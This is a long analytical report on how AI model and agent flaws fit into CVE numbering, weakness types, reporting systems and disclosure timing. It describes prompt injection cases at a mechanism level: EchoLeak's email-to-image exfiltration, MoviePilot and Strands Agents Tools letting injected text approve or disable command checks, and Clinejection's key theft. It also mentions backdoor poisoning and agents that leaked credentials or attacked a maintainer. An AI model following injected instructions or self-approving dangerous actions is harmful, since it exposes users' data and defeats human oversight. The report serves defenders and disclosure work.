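Suppose an agent framework loads saved models with pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as data. An attacker publishes a model file containing a hidden command, and the framework runs the command when it opens the file. This is an ordinary software vulnerability. A CNA can name the framework, list the versions that load files this way and choose an established weakness type. The maker can switch to a format that holds only data, and the CVE record can list the first version that uses it.

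If 20 frameworks have the same problem because they share faulty code, they share one CVE identifier. But if each framework's developers misused a function that they could have used safely, each framework gets its own.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, is closer to a flaw in model behaviour. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it, and Microsoft published the record in June 2025. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private files, follow the instructions, and put private information into the web address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker without the victim clicking anything.

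The model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data, but the attack also depended on the software around it. Copilot put a stranger's email in the same context as private files, and the browser fetched the image automatically. Microsoft could therefore name a product and describe a specific harm. The version field was little use because customers don't choose which version of Copilot they get. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers mainly learned from the record about a problem that no longer existed. They could still use it to ask whether anyone had stolen their data before the fix.

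A jailbreak that works on ten models from six companies is much harder to fit into the CVE list. If it only makes a chatbot write something offensive for the person who asked, it probably isn't a vulnerability under the rules, because the user gains no access and nobody loses any data. A CNA could also regard the model's training to refuse such requests as an imperfect defence, and so exclude most ways round it from the list.

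If a CNA decided that the jailbreak did count, the ten models would probably get ten identifiers, since the rules recommend separate ones for products that don't share vulnerable code. Most of the records would list no fixed version. The lists of affected versions might also be wrong within weeks, because providers keep changing their hosted models.

The table shows which fields a CNA could fill in for each flaw, and for a flaw in one operator's private settings.

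| Field | Unsafe file loading | EchoLeak | Jailbreak on ten models | One operator's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The framework | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Each model, if the finder tested it | No public product is at fault |
| Affected versions | A range of releases | Nothing a customer can check | Uncertain for hosted models | None |
| Weakness type | Loading untrusted data | Injection | Disputed | Excessive permissions |
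| Public reference | The maker's advisory | Microsoft's advisory | A paper or blog post | A page that would expose the operator |
| Remedy | Install a new release | Microsoft repaired the service | Often only partial | The operator changes the settings |

### When only one operator has the flaw

The last column covers the pseudonymous coding agent that posted its own credentials. If its operator wrote the program and never released it, the rules advise against assigning an identifier because it was never publicly available. If the operator used public software but gave the agent far more access than the default, the rules generally treat that as the operator's choice.

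A CVE identifier would do little good in any case, because nobody else runs the agent with those settings. The record must also link to a public page, which would show attackers where to find the agent.

The finder should still check whether the dangerous setting is the software's default. If it is, thousands of other operators may have the same problem, and the software's maker can fix it. Under guidance added to the rules in August 2026, CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it is surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable, though they may exclude one that is widely known and that the maker documents consistently. For OpenClaw, this would depend on whether the control panel accepts connections from the whole internet by default, which the scanning firms disagreed about.

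### CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection

A CVE number identifies one vulnerability, while a companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), assigns numbers to the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. According to Cisco, a working group of specialists from industry and government has been extending the CWE to AI. One entry, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions.

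By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. In some of them, the mistake is clearly in the software around the model. For example, Amazon's Strands Agents Tools was supposed to ask a person before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could turn off that check by sending the request through a second tool. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5.

MoviePilot, another program on the list, gave its AI model a tool for running commands on the operator's machine. Instructions on a web page or in a torrent's description could lead the model to run a command and also set the option confirming that a dangerous command was acceptable, in effect approving its own request. The record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as vulnerable and doesn't name a fixed one.

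Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, although the title of CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", implies that there is a proper way to make the input harmless. A fixed version listed in a CWE-1427 record therefore probably blocks one method of attack or limits what the agent can do after an attack succeeds.

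The 19 records are also a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. A CNA can classify a prompt injection under an older, more general weakness type, and many attacks never get a CVE record.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models and software, argues against most CVEs for models. It compares a model to an SQL database. If a website lets strangers slip commands into its database queries, the fault lies with the website, since the database is working as intended. NVIDIA argues that a model answering a hostile prompt is also working as intended, and that the application should have controlled access to the model and watched for malicious requests.

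NVIDIA suggests asking two questions about a proposed CVE. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users identify and fix it? According to NVIDIA, the answer to both is almost always no, including for jailbreaks, attacks that copy a model by asking it many questions, and attacks that recover private examples from its training data.

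The test about helping users is more convincing. Listing a particular model as jailbreakable would give its users little useful information, because every other model they might switch to can be jailbroken too.

The test about intended function conflicts with the CVE rules, which count an insecure default as a vulnerability even though the software works as its maker designed it. NVIDIA also defines a vulnerability as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the broader definition about security policies. And an application can't always compensate for a model's flaws. A web agent, for example, has to read pages written by strangers, so its developer can't just restrict access to people they trust.

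NVIDIA makes one exception, for poisoned weights. An attacker can create a backdoor by planting malicious examples in the training data, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. The poisoned weights are a particular file, so an advisory could give the file's hash, and operators could delete their copy if its hash matched.

Even here, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better than a CVE. The CVE rules let a CNA decide whether a product modified to be malicious counts as a vulnerability, but they exclude general-purpose code that was malicious from the start.

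### The AI Working Group's playbook

Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* says that AI and vulnerability specialists formed the CVE Program's AI Working Group in August 2024. The group was already drafting a document on the programme's position when the CVE Board was planning its 2025 conference.

On 1 October 2025, the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the draft focused on unsafe loading of model files and on prompt injection, and was meant to clarify when each should get a CVE identifier. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Attendees discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and how to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

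No final playbook seems to have come out by December 2026, and the rules that took effect in August have no section on AI. CNAs therefore have to apply the general rules case by case, and two CNAs could reasonably treat the same prompt injection differently.

### CERT/CC's thought experiment

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, CERT/CC staff and their colleagues (Spring, Galyardt et al., 2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. Their main example was the flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent, which CERT/CC had described in a note. They followed the flaw through every stage of the usual process for handling vulnerabilities, from discovery to repair.

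Scoring severity was an early problem. Scorers using CVSS, the standard scale, are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case. Developers might use gradient descent to sort holiday photos or to steer a car. Because a car could crash, the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, and the researchers doubted that this was sensible.

Coordination was harder still, with no vendor to notify, no list of affected products and no fix to install. Security teams normally find vulnerable systems with a scanner, but a scanner probably couldn't detect how somebody had trained a model. Spring and colleagues worried that the CVE number might have no practical effect, because nobody would connect it to the systems in use.

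They nevertheless concluded that the rules at the time, read literally, called for giving the flaw one CVE number. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, and the rules required a single identifier in such cases. The 2026 rules have a similar clause. But several of the researchers and CERT/CC's analysts thought that issues like this might be better treated as a category, such as a CWE entry.

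They did see one advantage in CVE identifiers, which can put a flaw on the work list of people who would otherwise never hear about it. When US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers.

### The case for numbering some models

A trained model is a better candidate for a CVE number than an algorithm. Spring and colleagues considered a trained model fairly clearly a product, and downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces them. If version 2 of an open model revealed an agent's credentials whenever a web page contained a certain phrase, while versions 1 and 3 did not, a record could name version 2, describe the effect and advise operators to move to version 3. That record would pass NVIDIA's test of helping users, even though the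 flaw is in the model.

Zafran argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favours bringing AI vulnerabilities into the existing system. Both companies sell security products that would have more to detect if there were more identifiers, but that interest doesn't by itself make the argument wrong.

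The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also suggested that AI engineers use something like the CVE system for flaws in models. The StackAware podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* calls this "a pretty bad recommendation" because CVEs already create a lot of noise and AI systems don't always respond the same way to the same input.

The worry about noise is reasonable, especially if every new jailbreak produced a record for every model. Inconsistent behaviour is less of an obstacle. Under the rules, a CNA needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, and the description could include how many times the finder tried the attack and how often it worked.

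The problem is harder with hosted models because a provider can change the model behind a name, or the filters around it, without telling anyone. A record of last month's behaviour may therefore no longer be accurate. Dated versions help if operators can choose them and the provider doesn't change them.

A sensible rule would be to assign a CVE number when a flaw belongs to an identifiable version of a model and operators can do something about it, such as switching to another version. The credential-leaking model would then get a number, but the jailbreak that works on ten models probably wouldn't.

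### How many AI flaws already have CVE records?

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One part of the system proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. The system sorted the records into those unrelated to AI, those describing traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain (such as a bug in a machine-learning library), and those describing adversarial attacks on AI itself. It then matched the adversarial attacks to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards agency.

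Roughly 2,000 of the records (about 1.57 per cent) concerned AI, and two thirds of these were supply-chain vulnerabilities. Only about 670 (0.52 per cent of all records) involved adversarial attacks. Maugeri found signs that people had reported more of these attacks from 2024, but some attack types on NIST's list were still underrepresented.

Because AI records are a small share of all records, small sorting errors could change the result. If the system mislabelled one ordinary record in 200 as an adversarial attack, it would add about 630 false attacks, nearly as many as the study's total. The split between supply-chain and adversarial flaws is therefore less certain than the decimal places suggest.

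*The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from the security firm Expel, gives a later count of more than 1,250 records across 50 types of product. This is lower than Maugeri's figure, so Expel presumably defines an AI-related flaw more narrowly.

Neither count shows how often models misbehave. The CVE rules exclude many behavioural flaws, and finders may not request a CVE number if they expect the request to be rejected. There could be few adversarial records because such flaws are rare, or because they are common but CNAs seldom accept them.

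### Who assigns the numbers

About 120 organisations could assign CVE identifiers when Spring and colleagues wrote their paper. By the end of March 2026, 502 could, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme.

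Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Forkast reports that the company can assign CVE identifiers for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. The rules give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign an identifier, so anyone seeking one for a flaw in an Anthropic product has to approach Anthropic first.

This makes sense because the maker knows its product best, but a company may be reluctant to announce its own mistakes. If a flaw is already public and the company refuses to number it or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the rules require a supervising organisation, called a Root, to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, to have another CNA number it. If the flaw isn't public and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute process.

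Anthropic's new role could help in cases like the archived SQLite server that it declined to patch. Under the rules, CNAs should assign identifiers even to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, with a tag to make that clear. A record might reach people who run the server under its original name. Anthropic's role doesn't help with a flaw in a customer's own agent, because that agent isn't Anthropic's product.

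AI companies also find large numbers of flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let some of them number those flaws, with a human checking the findings. Before assigning anything, a company in the pilot has to find out who else might be responsible:

- If the software's maker is itself a CNA, the company can't assign an identifier.
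- If the maker's security policy names another CNA, the company has to work with that one unless its terms make this impossible.
- If the maker isn't a CNA, the company has to explain that the maker can choose one. The company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

A volunteer who maintains a small agent framework could easily miss a message sent on Friday evening, and by Monday evening the AI company could be free to publish. The 72 hours aren't a deadline for a repair, though. Under the pilot, companies must also have a coordinated disclosure process for flaws of medium and high severity, and they should notify makers before going public and avoid exposing unrepaired flaws where possible. The time a slow maintainer gets will depend largely on the company's own disclosure policy.

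### When no supplier is clear

If no CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) covers a product, a request for a CVE identifier goes to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list. Anyone requesting an identifier from MITRE has to say what the flaw affects, categorise it, and declare a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. A researcher who has seen only an agent's public comments might not be able to say what the flaw affects.

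MITRE also won't look for the people who need a private warning. It says that receiving a request for an identifier does not make it a coordinator, and that the finder and the supplier are responsible for dealing with each other. The CVE rules let a CNA of last resort save effort by not notifying suppliers that aren't CNAs.

Agents make the routing harder because they combine components from many suppliers. Daniel Larson of CISA told a July 2026 forum that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it wasn't clear who should assign the identifier, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). CNAs of last resort sometimes have to decide on incomplete information, which suppliers may be too overloaded to check. These CNAs may also have to confer about who should take the case, then transfer the record if the right owner turns up later.

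The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has become a CNA for its own software tools. SecurityBrief US reports that the related CSAI Foundation is organising work with existing CNAs on how to coordinate agent-specific vulnerabilities. This work might eventually clarify who should assign a CVE ID to a flaw that spans a model, a framework and a tool, but it wouldn't reveal who operates a particular agent.

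### Who hears about a CVE?

Most people learn about a CVE record through a scanner. For example, a scanner that recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can match it to CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an update. Operators without a scanner can't realistically read the whole CVE list. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher who tracks the list, forecast about 70,000 new records for 2026, or roughly 190 a day.

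A scanner can also miss a match when names differ. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. For example, GCVE reproduces a record of a flaw in Context7, which supplies programming documentation to coding agents. The flaw let attackers' instructions steal credentials and delete files through a connected agent. The record misspells the name of Context7's maker, Upstash, as "Uptash", so a search for the correct name could miss the record.

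The Context7 record was also late. It gives 5 March 2026 as the date the flaw became public, but VulnCheck didn't publish the record until 18 August. Attackers could have learned about the flaw more than five months before anyone who relied on the CVE list.

To use a record like this, operators need to know which tools their agent connects to, and many add a tool once and forget about it. To use a record about a model, they would need to know even more. An agent that switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun did, might use the vulnerable model on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. Unless the operator logs which model answered each request, they may not know whether the record applies to them.

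## Which other reporting systems could carry a warning about model behaviour?

Someone who finds a flaw in model behaviour but can't get a CVE number for it can report it elsewhere. At least a dozen systems take reports about AI, and many accept problems that the CVE list leaves out. But a report only becomes a warning if somebody passes it to someone who can act on it. These systems mostly inform developers, regulators or researchers, and an agent's operator may be none of these.

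### Why "flaw" and not "vulnerability"

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure to machine learning. It argues that the usual security meaning of "vulnerability" is too narrow. If a hiring model marks down applicants from one ethnic group, nobody has broken into anything, but people still need a way to report it.

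Machine-learning models also make mistakes in normal use. People expect a spam filter to miss the occasional email, so one miss isn't worth reporting, but a simple recipe for getting any email past the filter is. To separate the two, the proposal defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope stated in the model card, which the model's maker publishes. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope is its limits, including known problems the maker won't fix soon.

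A report would then go through up to three steps:

1. The finder submits the inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The maker checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the problem is in scope and contradicts the model's intent.
3. If the maker rejects the report, the finder can appeal to a panel of independent experts.

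Suppose a malware detector's card lists a miss rate of 10 per cent for malicious files, and a finder submits 40 malicious files that the detector missed. The maker replies that the detector missed 97 of 1,000 malicious files chosen at random, which is consistent with the card. The finder can't check this because the maker's test files are confidential, but the panel can examine them in private and decide who is right. However, some behaviour is unacceptable even once, and that surely includes an agent posting its own credentials.

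Cattell and colleagues planned a trial for the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, written reports and a panel. According to *FLARE-AI*, which shares an author with their proposal, the trial showed that outsiders could test models in this structured way on a large scale. But the models' makers had agreed to take part. The panel settles disputes after a maker rejects a report, so it can't help a finder who doesn't know who the maker is.

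The pseudonymous coding agent has no public card. Its model probably has one, but the model's maker writes that card and can leave out awkward subjects. One sample statement in the proposal puts prompt injection out of scope for a model sold without protections. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it. Writing code would probably meet any reasonable threshold, so a provider couldn't dismiss the report by saying it only meant to offer a chatbot. The provider might then improve the model, but the operator still wouldn't know to cancel the leaked credentials.

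### What 12 reporting systems accept

*FLARE-AI* compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It also draws on input from 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Some of the security researchers among them tried a prototype form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

Anthropic and Google each run one of the 12 systems and OpenAI runs two, and each of these four covers only the company's own products. The other eight accept reports about any AI system, but the kinds of report differ. CERT/CC asks for vulnerabilities, while CISA asks for security incidents, which have already happened. The forms range from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

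Of these systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accept anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to a finder who worries that the operator of an unfamiliar agent will mistake them for an attacker, but it makes it harder for the report's recipient to ask them questions.

Eight of the systems have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others, such as affected vendors or governments. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. They looked at most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some practices may have changed.

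Better sharing of reports among developers would help when an agent's operator is unknown. A finder who misidentifies the agent's model will write to the wrong company, and that company could forward the report to the right one. Other developers could also check their own models for the same weakness.

### Following one report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is also the name of the open-source reporting tool the researchers built. It lets a finder fill in one form and send the report to several organisations. The researcher who saw the coding agent post its credentials could use it.

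The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the finder to specialist authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime. The form uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The researcher knows that an attacker could use the credentials but not whether anyone has, so this would probably be a vulnerability report.

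The form then asks about the affected system, what happened, the possible harm and how to reproduce the problem. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has 30. At the end, the researcher can download the report in a format other organisations' software can read, and choose who receives it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal.

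FLARE-AI suggests the developer and other suitable recipients when a researcher names a model, but this researcher doesn't know the model or its version. The first version of the form forced people to pick a model even if they didn't know it, and the designers added an "unknown" option after testers complained. This option lets the researcher report honestly, but FLARE-AI can't identify the right developer without a model name.

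Sending the report only to CERT/CC would be safer than sending it to every developer on the list, which would show all of them where to find the agent's credentials, though most would have nothing to do with the agent. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to the system that CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products.

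CERT/CC has experience and contacts that the researcher lacks, but it doesn't know who operates the agent either. The code-hosting site is more likely to have a working email address for the operator. FLARE-AI's recipients include AI developers, government agencies, incident databases and sites that host AI models, but apparently not sites where agents have accounts. Adding those sites would be a small change and would help more in this kind of case than adding another developer.

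The testers helped improve the FLARE-AI form, but the researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What an incident report should record

An operator who receives a warning will want to know how the agent went wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They list 17 elements, including the agent's messages and the protocols it uses to coordinate with other agents.

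Much of the list is there because an agent's mistake may begin long before anyone notices it. An attacker might plant an instruction in the agent's memory in March that has no effect until June. A record of the June conversation would not explain what happened, so the experts want a log of everything the agent read from its memory and every change it made to that memory.

They also distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. An agent may have 20 tools and use two of them during an attack. Its operator may have designed it to ask permission before posting, or a person may have approved a harmful post without reading it. These cases need different repairs, so the report should record both the tools and autonomy the agent was allowed and what it actually used.

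Finally, the report should show who gave the agent its task, which may have been a person or another agent. It should include the whole chain of delegation and whose permissions the agent used at each step. The table applies these ideas to the coding agent.

| Subject | What the report should record | What an outside finder could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and data | What the agent read, where it came from and what the agent saved | The issue report with the hidden instructions |
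| Tools | Every tool available, and each one the agent used | The public reply, which shows the result of one tool |
| Delegation | Who started the task and whose permissions the agent used | The name of the agent's account |
| Autonomy | What the agent could do without approval, and whether anyone approved the reply | At most a guess from how fast it replied |

Nearly everything in the middle column is on the operator's machine or in the model provider's logs, so a system that required all of it would exclude almost every outside finder. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be compulsory. It would be sensible to accept a short report from the finder and ask the operator for the rest, though someone would first have to reach the operator.

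A full report can also be dangerous. It might contain private messages or the agent's login tokens, and an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor just to make it disclose confidential information. The paper therefore distinguishes what an operator should log from what it should report. The logs may also be wrong, since an attacker who controls an agent might get it to alter them.

### Who must report to whom under EU law

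Most of these systems are voluntary, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name.

The provider usually has 15 days to report the incident after learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the European Commission immediately.

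Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to warn other people who run the same system. A separate article requires providers who correct a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules to tell its deployers, where applicable. But the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so that duty doesn't cover a hobbyist with a coding agent.

The reporting duty in Article 73 also depends on harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise an agent without triggering the duty if no death, serious damage or other listed harm follows. The leaked credentials alone would therefore probably not require a report, and the coding agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system anyway.

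Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The delay also covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The regulation doesn't postpone Article 73 by name, but it is hard to see how a provider could apply the article before those rules take effect.

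The same regulation changes where a company reports if it makes both the model and a high-risk system built on it. Such a company generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, which must then pass the information to the national authority. The AI Office can also investigate the company after an outsider complains, and order it to explain its systems and keep its records. A finder could complain about such a company's own agent, but the complaint would have to be about a breach of the Act, and a security flaw isn't necessarily a breach.

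Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on Article 73. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers can meet this duty. Pustozerova and colleagues consider its Commitment 9 the most detailed EU guidance on incident reporting, and note that it allows for the fact that providers can't reconstruct everything after an incident. Providers therefore have to keep some records in advance, which could help them trace an agent. But the report goes to a regulator, which has no list of agents' operators.

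### Notifying, archiving and counting

Some systems publish reports without trying to notify anyone in particular. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that have appeared in the news. It could include MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, which the press covered, but it is unsuitable for a flaw that is still secret. The AI Vulnerability Database also publishes what people submit. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither offered coordinated disclosure or gave companies a way to dispute an entry.

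Other reporting systems are most useful for statistics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that tracks AI incidents around the world, and Pustozerova and colleagues used it to chart how the number of incidents had changed. Governments may act in response to a rising count, but operators can't learn anything about their own agents from it.

| System | What it mainly does | Who hears about the problem |
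|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Notifies | Affected developers and vendors, then the public |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI | Notifies | Affected vendors |
| FLARE-AI | Notifies | The organisations the finder chooses |
| Article 73 | Notifies | National authorities or the AI Office |
| Code of practice | Notifies | The AI Office |
| AI Incident Database | Archives | Anyone who looks |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Archives | Anyone who looks |
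| OECD monitor | Counts | Anyone following the trends |

With a subscription service, the sender would not have to work out whom to warn, because people would sign up for the warnings they need. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a centre that would label each report and send it to whoever had subscribed to that label. In the paper's examples, Meta subscribes to reports about its model Llama 3.3, and government agencies subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

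Operators could subscribe too. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a Llama model could follow both labels from a throwaway email address without giving a name. The centre would have to tell operators less than it tells developers, because attackers could also subscribe. Before a repair was ready, it might tell operators only to disconnect a certain tool. Agent software could sign operators up during installation, as it could with a registry. But subscriptions would not help with the leaked credentials, which concern one operator and have no label that the operator would know to follow.

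## What should a finder do when nobody answers?

A finder may write to the host, the site where the agent has its account, and the likely model provider, and receive only ticket numbers. Disclosure policies have rules for silence, but those rules are meant for software companies, which have usually received the report even if they don't reply. An unknown operator may never have seen it.

### What the policies allow

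Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report by default, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. It can also decline a case because of the flaw's scope or severity, or because CERT/CC couldn't add much, and it might well decline one involving a single hobbyist's agent.

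CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises finders who are handling a case themselves. A finder who can't find any way to contact the vendor may publish the report or ask a coordinator to keep trying, with no minimum wait. If the vendor replied at first and then stopped, CERT/CC considers it non-responsive after at least two weeks of silence, provided an agreed publication date has passed or six weeks have passed since its last reply. The finder should still send the vendor a copy a few days before publishing.

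Some finders are stricter. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* gives a silent vendor 14 days because the firm has found that vendors who stay silent that long rarely reply.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. It sets no fixed deadline, which OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls "developer-friendly". But OpenAI may publish a flaw if notifying the vendor or maintainer "may be futile", for example because nobody can reach them. It may instead tell a response team or CISA.

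Neither organisation's rules mention an operator, so a finder has to adapt them. The 45 days give a vendor time to write a patch, and publication then lets its customers protect themselves. If one unknown person runs the agent, nobody is writing a patch during those 45 days, and attackers may be the only readers who can use the notice. OpenAI's futility clause has a similar gap, because it covers when to stop trying to reach someone, but failing to reach an operator is no evidence that publication would help. A finder who borrows these rules should use the deadline to review the options, and publish only if somebody could use the information to protect themselves.

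Vendors also have more reason to answer. CERT/CC's *Unresponsive Vendor* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission took legal action against the hardware maker ASUS, partly because the company lacked an adequate process for handling security reports. A hobbyist with a coding agent is unlikely to face similar action.

### Who gains time?

According to CERT/CC, disclosure aims to help defenders act without giving attackers more of an advantage. Waiting serves that aim only if a defender is using the time to act.

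A case from early 2026 shows how waiting for a reply can go wrong even when the vendor is easy to identify. The makers of the coding agent Cline had set up another agent to sort incoming bug reports. The security researcher adnanthekhan explains in *Clinejection* that instructions in a report's title could make this agent run commands, which an attacker could use to steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The researcher reported the flaw privately on 1 January, then contacted the company's security mailbox, a developer and the chief executive, but received only an automatic ticket number.

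The researcher published everything on 9 February, after 39 days, and Cline made its first repairs the same day. Someone else had probably found the flaw by then, because Cline's release system had failed suspiciously between 31 January and 3 February. Cline cancelled the wrong key, and on 17 February someone used the key that still worked to publish an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed users' data.

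Under RCE Security's rule, the researcher would have published on 15 January, about two weeks before the first suspicious failures. Cline might then have fixed the flaw in time, but attackers might also have come sooner. The eventual publication worked because Cline noticed the post and could fix the problem within hours. If an operator never sees the post, publication only helps attackers, by giving them a working method.

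Telling a coordinator has few drawbacks by comparison. The report stays private, though before publication CERT/CC may share it with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, which could include the site where the agent has its account. The defender gains time unless the report sits in a queue. CERT/CC tells the reporter if it decides not to help, but a finder shouldn't hold back other private warnings while waiting.

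The people and services that deal with the agent can often protect themselves without the operator. A project can stop accepting the agent's code, a site can suspend its account, and a company that issued a leaked key can cancel it. Warning them lets them act immediately, and it helps attackers very little if the warning is private and leaves out the method. But the operator may lose an account or a service because of a mistaken report, so a warning should say what the finder saw and not accuse the operator of anything.

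A finder can also publish the class of flaw without naming an agent, for example by explaining that coding agents may leak any credentials they can reach while reading bug reports. Operators who read the notice gain time to check their own set-ups, but attackers can use it to look for matches, which leaves operators who miss it worse off than before. Attackers may have found Cline this way. The security firm Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, and adnanthekhan's own published tool automated another part of the attack.

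The description also has to be general enough not to lead attackers to the flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who hears which feature of a product has a flaw can often find it. If a finder names the product, the notice should give its users something they can do at once, such as disconnecting a tool.

Publishing everything helps attackers more than any other option. CERT/CC says publication can help identify companies that unknowingly build on a flawed component, and it could also help find thousands of operators who share one flaw. The best evidence that it could work for a single operator is the MJ Rathbun case, in which publicity brought the operator forward after six days. However, the matplotlib maintainer had published only a complaint, with no method of attack.

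Some maintainers think secrecy is losing its value. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, which would make keeping it private pointless. ROI AI (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that publishing such flaws puts maintainers under time pressure and enables attackers. Easy rediscovery is a good reason to shorten the wait when someone can repair the flaw. When nobody can, it is a reason to warn the people around the agent sooner, since they can act without a patch.

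### Telling the agent itself

The agent is often the only party that replies, so a finder may be tempted to tell it about the flaw, and it might pass the message on. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents answered routine emails themselves and sent suspicious ones to their owners.

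The operator may not want to hear from the agent. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, MJ Rathbun's operator said that when the agent reported comments on its code, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". If a finder had posted a warning as a comment, the operator could have received it and told the agent to handle it.

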